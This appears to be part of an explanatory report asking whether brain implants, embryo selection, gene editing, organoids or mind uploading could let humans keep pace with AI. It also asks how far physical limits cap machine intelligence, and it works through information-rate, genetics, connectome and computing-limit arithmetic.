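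The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister's survey gives rates from about 5 bits per second for memorising digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The result also depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits per second when counting sounds, but about 13 when counting words.

People read at an estimated 28 to 45 bits per second and expert typists type at 10, so Musk is right that people take in text faster than they can type it. But the typing figure is for an expert copying a manuscript. Someone composing new sentences also has to decide what to say, and an implant wouldn't make that decision any faster.

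*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a published criticism by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. They argue that controlling movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. If so, a fast link could matter a great deal for guiding a robotic arm or an exoskeleton, but it would matter less for judging a proof or a diagnosis, which takes deliberate thought.

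Angle makes a related objection. Deciding whether to throw a basketball through the left hoop or the right one takes a single bit, but making the shot depends on a constant exchange between eyes, muscles and balance. He calculates that even a crude description of someone's posture takes about 465 bits per second. Angle argues that people who have lost their sight or movement want that experience back, and wouldn't be satisfied with a spoken summary of a view or a robot that takes orders. This is a good reason to build high-capacity implants, but not a reason to think they would help people keep up with AI. Angle accepts that if Zheng and Meister are right, what most needs replacing may be "our thinking".

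All these measurements also come from people using their natural bodies. Jiang notes that they therefore can't rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the brain, and calls the size of any such stream an open empirical question. The clearest evidence for it would be an implant user who was far faster than the best unaided people at a task such as typing new text. So far, the typing and speech implants in the table are much slower than expert typists.

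Electrode capacity doesn't seem to be the only obstacle. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics reports that its device transferred more than 200 bits per second in the company's own benchmark, about 20 times Zheng and Meister's estimate for a whole person. The benchmark measures how fast the device can transfer information, not how quickly someone can express a thought.

Jiang explains why the gap between the two could widen as implants improve. A decoder that reaches deeper into the brain may pick up words that the person is reading silently, imagining or holding back. The person then has to confirm which words they mean to send, which takes time. Software can save some of that time by predicting what the person wants to say, but the more it fills in, the less of the message comes from the person.

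A faster link also speeds up only the part of the work spent sending and receiving information. Suppose someone working with an AI spends 12 minutes of each hour typing and the other 48 reading and thinking. An implant that made typing instantaneous would let them do 60/48, or 1.25, times as much work. Licklider's diary showed that 85% of his thinking time went on preparation, so he could have worked almost seven times as fast if a machine had taken it over. That kind of help doesn't require an implant, because software can already look up papers and plot graphs for someone sitting at a screen.

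The main problem for the doctors who used GPT-5.4 was that they often left out good advice that was already on the screen, and a faster connection would not have fixed that either.

### Faster interaction with a stronger machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, support human enhancement but don't expect it to let people keep up with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they argue that screens already send information from the internet into the brain, and that the visual system is very good at absorbing words. To teach someone faster than reading does, an implant would have to connect new knowledge with the person's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, scientists are still a long way from understanding the "data format" the brain uses for these.

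Koch's own research gives this objection some support. The science writer John Horgan recalls in *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*, a *Scientific American* blog post, that Koch once told him the brain's code was almost certainly less simple and universal than the genetic code. It seems to vary between species and even between senses, since sounds change in a fraction of a second and smells linger. If so, learning to write images into the visual cortex might not help engineers much with writing a chemistry course into the brain.

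Yudkowsky and Soares add that progress in understanding the brain's format might help AI first. Researchers could use a half-understood version of it in their machines before anyone had made it work in a person. This is speculation, but it points to a weakness in plans to keep up through neuroscience, because machines can use some of the same discoveries without surgery.

Niplav's objection applies even to an implant that works well. The argument is that most proposals for merging people with AI amount to faster interaction between the two. Someone with a keyboard can probably give a computer all the same instructions as someone with an implant, only more slowly. So the implant multiplies the person's speed by some fixed amount, and a machine can match that gain by improving.

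While the AI in a hybrid is weaker than the person at most of the work, its weaknesses limit what the pair can do. Once the AI is stronger, the person becomes the bottleneck, and companies may do better with AI alone. Niplav expects the person to hold the AI back because people think more slowly and because an advanced AI may use ideas that someone has to translate into human terms.

Suppose an AI has to wait one minute for a person's approval at every step. The pair can take at most 60 steps an hour, however fast the AI works. An implant that halved the wait would allow 120, while an AI that needed no approval might take thousands. If the person intervened only once a day, the pair would avoid most of the delay, but the speed of the connection would hardly matter. A fast connection is most valuable when the AI needs help often, but not at every step, and the person can give it quickly.

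The override condition leads to a similar conclusion. A faster link would let a person check more answers in an hour, and perhaps more of the evidence behind each one. But sending a correction faster doesn't make it more likely to be right, so speed alone wouldn't move the crossover point.

Musk intends his third layer to be more than fast interaction, but niplav finds the comparison with the limbic system unconvincing. Unlike the limbic system, an advanced AI might be an agent that has its own goals and is more intelligent than the cortex. Feeling that an idea is one's own also doesn't show who produced it. Someone who experienced every AI answer as a personal insight might find the AI's mistakes even harder to notice, since the experiments on reliance suggest that people already struggle to notice them when they know the advice comes from a machine.

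### Adding memory or brain tissue

The best reply is that a deeper connection could change the person as well as the link. Niplav suggests that an implant might make long-term memory more reliable and expand working memory, the set of things a person can keep in mind at once, from about seven items to eleven. People might also send each other whole mental models instead of explaining them. More ambitiously, a computer could run extra cortical columns, the small groups of neurons that repeat across the surface of the brain, and connect them to the biological ones.

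Such an implant would raise the human-side ceiling, whereas a faster link only helps people use the abilities they have. Someone who could hold more of a proof in mind might notice errors they now miss. An implant might also let people follow several lines of thought at once, which would remove the one-at-a-time limit that Zheng and Meister consider most puzzling. Niplav offers these only as possibilities and doesn't explain how to build such implants.

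Extra long-term storage looks like the least useful item on the list. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's connections could store at most about 50 terabytes. Someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would collect less than 4 gigabytes. Both figures are very rough, but the gap is more than 10,000-fold, so lack of space is probably not why people forget things. A device that helped them store or recall the right memory would be more useful than one that only added capacity.

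Living tissue might connect to the brain more closely than wires can. On November 17, 2026, Neuralink received a US patent for an interface made of neurons grown outside the body, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Surgeons would lay the neurons on the surface of the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. Electrodes or a camera would read their activity, and light would send signals to them. This could mean pushing fewer wires into the brain, but a patent doesn't show that an invention works in people. The brain would also have to learn what the new neurons' signals meant, as the monkeys did with their artificial sensations.

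If the additions are electronic, it becomes harder to say what the biological brain contributes. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a merged mind would be insignificant, and the whole would hardly differ from a pure AI. A survey quoted by a commenter on niplav's post describes this argument and replies that much depends on the design. An extension that copied the brain's architecture and joined it gradually might leave the person roughly human in character and values.

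That could preserve the person without preserving the hybrid's advantage. If the added columns did most of the useful thinking, a company could run them without the person, unless they depended on something only the biological brain supplied. If enough columns were added, they would gradually replace the brain, and the result would be more like a mind upload than an implant.

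## Can genetic enhancement or mind uploading do better?

An implant leaves the brain's own abilities mostly unchanged, and the brain seems to be the slower of the two. Genetic enhancement would produce people who think better from birth. Whole-brain emulation would move a mind onto a computer, where it would no longer be limited to the speed of living cells. Parents can already buy a weak form of genetic enhancement. Emulation is much further off. One of the most advanced attempts so far is a simulated fruit fly that can't remember anything.

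### Choosing an embryo

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and the parents and their doctor choose which one to transfer to the womb. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Choosing the embryo with the highest score for intelligence only selects among the gene combinations the parents produced, without changing any genes.

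The expected gain is the best embryo's likely lead over the average one, multiplied by the spread of predicted scores among siblings. Suppose there are ten embryos and the predictor explains 10% of the variance in IQ:

1. IQ has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points. The predictions therefore have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.10, or 4.74 points, across the population.
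2. Siblings have only half as much genetic variance as the population, so the spread among them is 4.74 × √0.5, or 3.35 points.
3. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.
4. The expected gain is 1.54 × 3.35, or about 5 IQ points.

More embryos help, but less and less.

| Embryos | Best embryo's expected lead (standard deviations) | IQ gain if the predictor explains 10% | IQ gain if it explains 19% |
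|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.9 | 15.0 |

Even ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number, according to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critique in the genetics newsletter The Infinitesimal. If the best embryo fails to implant, using the second-best cuts the gain from 5.2 points to 3.4, because the second-best of ten is only about one standard deviation above the mean.

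The 10% figure can also mislead because most studies test polygenic scores on unrelated people, as King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* explains. In these studies, a score may predict IQ partly because it reflects the kind of family someone grew up in. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* lists several reasons for this, including that people tend to choose partners like themselves and that parents pass on a home environment along with their genes. Siblings share a family, so these differences between families don't help distinguish one embryo from another. If a predicted difference of one point between siblings corresponded to an actual difference of only 0.8 points, the gain from selecting among ten embryos would fall from 5.2 points to 4.1.

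### The predictors of 2025 and 2026

Genetic predictors of IQ have improved quickly. When The Infinitesimal published its critique, existing predictors explained 4.9% of the variance in IQ, which would give a gain of less than 4 points from choosing among ten embryos. The Infinitesimal assumed that predictors of this type could explain at most 14% within families, and calculated that this would give a gain of 6 points. For comparison, one person's results on two IQ tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average.

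In 2025 the company Herasight began offering an IQ predictor for embryo selection, with a gain of 6 to 9 points, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. A competitor, Nucleus Genomics, screens embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also sells predictions of height, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. In September 2026 Nucleus presented a model that uses about 7 million genetic variants. The company estimates a 14.3-point difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports. The expected gain over an average embryo is 7.2 points, which is a better measure of the benefit because few parents would otherwise choose the lowest-scoring embryo.

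Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry and reported that it explained about 19% of the variation. At 19%, the formula gives 7.1 points, so the company's estimate is consistent with its reported accuracy. The 19% is higher than the supposed maximum of 14%, perhaps partly because of measurement error. A short test measures ability imprecisely, so a predictor explains less of the variation in test scores than in ability. If only 60% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in ability, a predictor that explains 12% of the variation in scores explains 20% of the variation in ability.

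No company has yet followed children chosen this way into adulthood. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that there was too little evidence of benefit and safety for clinics to offer polygenic screening. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

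Selecting embryos with a genetic predictor can raise average IQ even if the predictor ranks individuals poorly. Siblings' IQs typically correlate at about 0.45. At that level, if a predictor explains 19% of the variance in IQ, the embryo it scores highest out of ten would grow up to outscore a randomly chosen sibling only about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

Seven points would be a noticeable gain for one person. Across a whole population, the effect would be largest at the top. If every family chose from ten embryos and IQ still followed a bell curve, about four times as many people would score above 160. There would be many more exceptional scientists, but their abilities would still be within the existing human range. They would also take a long time to arrive. A child conceived in December 2026 won't be 20 until 2047, whereas hybrids in fast chess lost nearly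 all of a measurable lead between 2007 and 2017.

### Repeated selection and gene editing

Repeated selection would get around the limit on the number of embryos. A laboratory would choose the best embryos from several couples, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and choose again. Each generation would take months instead of decades, and only after the last round would anyone have to wait for a child to grow up. At 5.2 points a round, five rounds would add about 26 points.

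That estimate is probably too high, because each round uses up some of the variation that the next one needs. Many of the variants in a polygenic score are also only markers near the DNA that affects the trait, and they become less reliable as each generation reshuffles the genome. Nobody could check how far the predictions had drifted, because the embryos in the middle generations would never grow into people who could be tested. The method also depends on making working eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have done this in mice, but doctors can't offer it to people.

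Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. A single edit might prevent a disease caused by one faulty gene, but raising intelligence would be much harder because it depends on thousands of variants, most of them with tiny effects. Suppose, for illustration, that each edit added 0.2 IQ points and had a 1% chance of doing serious harm. A gain of 15 points would take 75 edits, and more than half of the embryos would suffer at least one harmful error. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". His company sells embryo selection, so he has a reason to play down a rival method, but the technical barriers are real.

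Both methods involve biological trade-offs. If genetic scores for intelligence and heart disease are unrelated, the embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten has only a one in ten chance of also having the lowest predicted risk of heart disease. Parents who select for one usually give up most of what they could have gained on the other. Many variants also affect more than one trait, so a change that raises IQ could have an unwanted effect on another trait. Some gains may be available because they once had drawbacks that no longer matter much, such as a brain that needs more food, but others may not have evolved for reasons that still apply.

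Geneticists also don't fully understand what the scores measure. The Infinitesimal describes a 2022 analysis by Young and colleagues that separately estimated how variants affect the IQ of people who inherit them and how they are associated with a child's IQ when a parent carries them but doesn't pass them on. The two estimates had a correlation of −0.59. Taken literally, variants that raise a child's IQ when inherited tend to be associated with a lower IQ when only the parent has them. If this effect were real, some of the gain from selecting an embryo might disappear in the next generation. According to The Infinitesimal, some hidden bias in the data is more likely, and it could distort the scores themselves.

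Even if the science works, who uses it will matter. D'Agostino (2026) notes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already paying for a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. A small group of enhanced people might greatly help their own families but do little to help humanity keep up with machines.

### Enhancing adults

None of this helps anyone already born. Some advocates propose editing genes in adult brains, which would avoid the twenty-year wait but is still speculative. The editing tool would have to reach a large share of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Many of the genes that affect intelligence probably do so while the brain is growing, so changing them at 40 might achieve little.

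Brain organoids, the lab-grown tissue mentioned at the start, have at least become part of living brains. In September 2026, a team led by Stanford University described mice with a cortex, the outer layer of the brain, grown from human-derived cells. Hashemi (2026) explains in *Scientists Created Mice With Half-Human Brains* that the purpose was to study brain diseases. According to McRae (2026) in *Hybrid human-mouse brain created in landmark lab experiment*, the human tissue integrated with the animals' nervous systems much better than in earlier work. But the researchers added the tissue to brains that were still forming, unlike an adult's, and the experiment wasn't designed to make the mice more intelligent.

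The modelling study *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* describes hypothetical organoids large enough to match advanced AI. In the model, AI's ability grows exponentially and people add only as much augmentation as they need to stay competitive, until implants alone are no longer enough.

The model sets no limit on how much processing power implants can add, but they still fall behind because it requires a person's own brain to do the thinking behind any genuine consent, and a natural brain can follow only so much of what a machine is doing. Organoids escape this limit because the model treats them as part of the brain. The model also assumes that a larger organoid poses a greater risk to the person's sense of identity, so it favours combining a smaller organoid with an implant.

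So organoids succeed in the model because of its assumptions, and their success isn't evidence that the technology would work. The assumption of unlimited growth is especially generous. If processing power grew in proportion to the amount of tissue, keeping up with an AI that had doubled its ability ten times since reaching human level would take 1,023 extra brains, or about 1.4 tonnes of living tissue that would need a blood supply. The study acknowledges that it doesn't model how quickly augmentation technology could develop, which matters most in a race.

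### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation would copy the brain into software, avoiding the difficulties of improving living tissue. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain by any means. An emulation produces those outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of biological detail.

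They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. A chatbot trained on a person's emails is therefore not an upload, even if it sounds like them.

The process has four main steps:

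1. After death, technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and scan each slice, usually with an electron microscope.
2. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the connections between them. People then correct the software's mistakes. The finished wiring map is a connectome.
3. Researchers write equations for how the neurons and synapses behave, and adjust them to match recordings from living brains.
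4. A computer runs the model, which receives information from a real or simulated body and controls its movements.

Scanning destroys the brain, so the original person would die. Philosophers disagree about whether the copy would be the same person. The answer does not affect the forecast, which depends only on whether a human mind can compete with machines.

Mapping has made the most progress. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. On September 3, 2026, Google and its partners published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, containing about 166,000 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. The table compares the wiring researchers have mapped with the activity they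 can record, using data mostly from the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Wiring mapped in detail | Activity recorded at one time |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About half of the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain scanned, with corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | Whole brain and nerve cord | Whole brain, but without separating every neuron |
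| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons, or 1% |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain | Very small areas, in medical patients |

At $100 a neuron, a human connectome would cost about $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva. The raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least 2 billion one-terabyte drives. The best recent compression, if it worked as well here, would reduce that to 16 to 22 million drives. Falling costs could eventually make these numbers manageable. Preserved tissue doesn't change, so a laboratory can take as long as it needs to scan it.

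### From a wiring map to a mind

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model based on a fly's wiring map, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, to a simulated body, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, which gradually fade, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae without prerecorded movements.

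But the fly can't learn, because its synapses never change. Real fruit flies remember courtship rejections and the results of earlier fights. Even with all its old memories, an upload that couldn't form new ones would be of little use at work, because it might understand a question but would have no lasting record of the answer.

Besides the gap in memory, most models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Scientists don't know whether an emulation needs only the connections between neurons or also individual proteins and the supporting cells around the neurons. Standard electron microscope scans reveal little about proteins or neuromodulators, so a laboratory that wrongly assumed the connections were enough might have to start again with another brain.

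The hardest problem may be working out how a particular person's neurons behave. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not exactly how strongly they affect each other. Recordings from the living brain could supply that information, but no method can record every neuron in a human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect one in the foreseeable future. They propose first learning how structure relates to function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then using that to interpret larger brains. Nobody knows how well rules learned from flies would apply to people.

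Computing power seems to be a smaller obstacle. By one estimate, a single modern chip can already calculate fast enough to run a simplified model of a mouse brain, but it has far too little memory. Researchers have also used large clusters of chips to run simplified models close to the size of a human brain. Those models were tests of the hardware and didn't copy anyone's brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) reported a plan for a digital model of the human brain. Scientists would train it on data they plan to collect over five years. It is unclear whether the model is feasible or how useful it would be. A model trained to predict brain data might also be a simulation rather than an emulation.

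### Would an upload keep up?

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, survey an older debate about whether uploading would help. The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed uploading as a way for people to keep up with machines. But he also expected human-level AI to arrive first, and he thought uploads would be weaker than AI unless they became radically non-human, because the human mind evolved for a world very different from a digital one.

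Yudkowsky compared uploading with enlarging a bird until it could carry passengers, while keeping it alive and healthy throughout. It is much easier to work out the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747. Similarly, engineers may find it easier to discover how intelligence works and build an AI than to upgrade a human mind.

Uploading might, however, let people reproduce intelligence without understanding it. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue by analogy that someone who knows nothing about architecture but wants a sturdy house may do better to copy an existing one than to design their own.

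Events since 2015 support the airliner analogy, because AI systems now solve famous problems in mathematics and no one had to scan a brain to build them. The house analogy also assumes that a builder can see what needs copying, but brain researchers still don't know which parts of the brain a working copy would need. The two analogies concern different goals, though, and a person who wants to live on as software still needs a copy of their own brain, however capable AI becomes.

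If uploading did work, it would remove some of the limits that implants leave in place. In the earlier example, an AI had to wait one minute for a person's approval at each step. An upload running 1,000 times as fast as a brain could consider each step just as carefully in 0.06 seconds. It could also check a proof for what felt like a week while only about ten minutes passed. Unlike a faster connection, this extra thinking time might help the upload find more of the AI's errors, and so raise the crossover point.

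Software also has advantages that don't depend on speed. A skilled upload could copy itself, or test a change on a copy and restore the original if the change went badly. If a research team were among the first uploads, its members could do decades of work before anyone else caught up. At 100 times normal speed, they would do 50 years of thinking in six months. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that such a group would hold tremendous power, so other people would need very good reasons to trust it.

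But AI would have most of the same advantages. It can already run on faster chips and make copies of itself, and its developers can choose a design that uses computing power efficiently, whereas an emulation has to reproduce a great deal of biological detail to think at all. If an emulated mind needed 100 times as much computing power as an equally capable AI, a data centre could run 100 AIs in place of each upload. The AI would probably be easier to improve as well, because engineers design software so that they can change it, while brains did not evolve to be easy to edit.

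Uploads might still keep control of AI for a while if they arrived first. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider uploading the most promising way to enhance human abilities, partly because software escapes many of the limits of a physical brain. Even so, they think AI will probably outperform uploads in every field eventually. They suggest uploading might give people some time, but they wrote when it still seemed possible that uploads would come first.

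Competition could also change what uploads are like. The economist Robin Hanson argued that employers would want many copies of the best workers. Uploads willing to be copied would soon outnumber the others, and so would those who didn't mind being deleted as long as another copy survived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that uploads might replace more and more of their own skills with efficient modules that have no consciousness, until nobody is left to experience anything. Even if such uploads kept up with AI, it would be hard to describe that as people keeping up.

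### How much of the hybrid would be human?

People who kept their biological brains and added electronics to them would face a similar problem. De Garis's dilution argument is that the biological part of such a mind would become insignificant. Suppose the electronic part starts with the same processing power as the brain and doubles every year. The brain supplies half the total at first, about 0.1% after ten years and about one part in a million after 20. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who supports connecting brains to computers, made the same argument and thought enhancement would keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

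However, a small part of a mind can strongly influence the rest. The hypothalamus is about the size of an almond, but when it makes a person hungry, the much larger cortex starts planning how to get food. A biological brain might set the goals of a much larger electronic mind in the same way. It would then still influence what the hybrid did, even if it added almost nothing to the hybrid's abilities.

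Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that an extension built like the brain could preserve a person's character, while one that worked very differently could change how the brain works. The engineer Kevin Warwick suggested that even smaller changes might produce "cyborg values" that ordinary people wouldn't share.

However, the more closely a brain-like extension copied the brain, the more of the brain's weaknesses it would probably copy too, such as slow deliberate thought and an inability to consider several chess moves at once. Engineers could remove those weaknesses by making the extension less like a brain, but each change would weaken the reason to expect the person's character to survive. Moravec's uploads faced the same choice between staying recognisably human and staying competitive.

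## Where does the ceiling on machine intelligence lie?

The height of the ceiling on machine intelligence matters if people can keep up only until machines reach it. The laws of physics limit how much computing a given amount of energy can support. Some problems are so hard, or provide so little information, that extra intelligence barely improves the answer. Companies could also run short of electricity, chips or training data. These limits would stop machines at very different levels of ability, and at most of those levels a person would have nothing to add.

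### The energy cost of erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit. The amount is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, that comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why erasing a bit can produce heat. Erasing sets the bit to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, so the bit itself no longer shows which it was. But at the smallest scale, the laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so the information must move elsewhere. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, the result is heat.

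The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At Landauer's limit, that is enough energy for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. Estimates of the brain's computing power usually count arithmetic operations instead. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, estimates that each operation erases about ten bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers, for example, turns 16 bits of input into 8 bits of output, which erases 8 bits, and the steps in between erase a few more. The brain's 20 watts would therefore allow about 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second.

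Forethought also estimates that everything a person learns in a lifetime takes about 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 30 years, or roughly a billion seconds, that is about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| What 20 watts can run | Arithmetic operations per second |
|---|---|
| AI chips of 2025 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| A human brain (rough estimate) | 10¹⁵ |
| The best chips that current technology could produce | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
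| A computer at Landauer's limit | 7 × 10²⁰ |

By this measure, the brain is about five times as energy-efficient as a 2025 chip, but a computer at the limit would be about 700,000 times as efficient as the brain. The estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, since scientists don't know how much of what happens inside a neuron matters for thinking. Even then, a computer at the limit would be thousands of times as efficient as the brain. More operations don't guarantee more intelligence, but the limits on energy efficiency are no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level.

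Landauer's limit may also be avoidable, because it applies only to operations that lose information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only steps that it could run backwards. Such a computer could in principle recover the energy it puts into each step. Real machines make errors, though, and correcting an error means erasing something. Cooling the computer would reduce the energy each erasure needs, but on Earth the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the computer saved.

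### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Quantum mechanics limits a system with average energy E to 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd took E to be all the energy in the kilogram, given by E = mc². Splitting that energy among more processors doesn't change the total, because each one then runs more slowly.

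This computer is impractical because it would have to convert all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would require about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off.

Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter is about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, with each atomic nucleus storing one bit. Most designs would overheat long before reaching that speed. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 100 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Landauer's limit therefore matters more than Lloyd's unless a machine erases almost no bits.

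Signals also travel faster in machines than in brains. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second. At those speeds, a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain or to travel between data centres in cities 300 kilometres apart. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while the clock in an ordinary chip ticks billions of times. However, an AI may need far more steps than a brain to reach the same answer, so these differences don't make it millions of times faster at thinking.

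Forethought measures the remaining room for improvement in factors of ten. It counts better software as if it were extra hardware and calls the total "effective compute".

- **Chips:** about six factors of ten, from 2025 technology to Landauer's limit.
- **Energy and chip production:** about five. AI chips used only 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could rise about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold.
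- **Software:** about twelve. Forethought expected training GPT-6 to take 10²⁹ operations, five factors of ten more than a human lifetime of learning. It added four to ten more because the brain isn't the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution had to build the brain out of living cells.

The total is 23 factors of ten without leaving the Earth. Capturing all the Sun's energy would add another nine. Forethought stresses that progress could slow long before these gains are reached, because of regulation or because each improvement gets harder to find. The software figure is the least certain of the three, since it depends on judgements about how much better a learner could be than the brain.

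### When more intelligence doesn't help

Even a machine with all that computing power couldn't solve some problems, because the work they require grows much faster than computing power can. A plan with 60 yes-or-no choices has 2⁶⁰ possible versions. If a computer can barely check them all, one that is 1,000 times faster can handle only 70 choices, because each extra choice doubles the work. A computer faster by all 23 of Forethought's factors of ten could handle about 136.

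Many problems have shortcuts that avoid checking every possibility, but some don't. Mathematicians have proved that the time needed to find perfect play in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. In practice, though, perfection often isn't necessary. Engines play superb chess without having solved the game, and a delivery company can accept a route 1% longer than the shortest one.

Chaos limits prediction in a similar way, because tiny measurement errors keep growing, as in weather forecasts. If an error doubles every day, measuring 1,000 times as accurately extends a useful forecast by only ten days. In weather, the smallest disturbances grow fastest, so better measurements extend the forecast even less. Once a forecaster has the best possible model, only better measurements can help, and eventually those stop helping too.

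In other cases, the information needed for a better answer is missing. Suppose two diseases cause identical symptoms, and 70% of patients with those symptoms have the more common one. Neither a medical student nor a machine running at Landauer's limit could be right more than 70% of the time from the symptoms alone. A blood test might distinguish the diseases. An intelligent machine would order one, but it would still have to wait for the result.

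The time that experiments take also limits how fast intelligence can advance a field. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years. If a field needed ten such trials in sequence, a brilliant scientist might find a way to skip eight of them and finish in 10 years instead of 50, but thinking faster wouldn't shorten the remaining two.

All of these limit the results an intelligent system can achieve, which is different from limiting its ability. In the two-disease example, a good doctor and a far more capable machine would both score 70%. The machine might reach its answer in a second, treat a million patients at once, and do much better on a different disease. For the same reason, a draw in chess doesn't show that the players are equally skilled.

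AI researchers run into this problem whenever their tests become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure ability separately from the limits of any one test. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models with very different values of C can score nearly 100% on an easy benchmark, but harder benchmarks reveal the difference. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60, GPT-4.5's is 2.09 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year, even though scores on many individual tests had stopped rising.

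### Does intelligence have diminishing returns?

A ceiling doesn't have to be a wall. Each improvement could cost so much more than the one before that machines would in practice stop improving. The best evidence for this comes from the same data. Ho and colleagues modelled capability as rising with the logarithm of training compute, the number of operations used to train a model:

C = k ln F + b

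F is the training compute, b is the quality of the algorithms, and k is about 0.17. If the algorithms stay the same, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take about 28 times the compute. Two such improvements would take about 800 times the compute, and three would take about 22,000 times.

Applied to Forethought's estimate, the formula implies that all 23 factors of ten, up to the physical limits on Earth, would yield only about 16 steps of that size. The uncertainty in k puts the range at 11 to 19. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the vast distance between today's computers and those physical limits matters much less than it seems. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post, adds that chip progress is already reaching its limits and that algorithmic progress probably will too.

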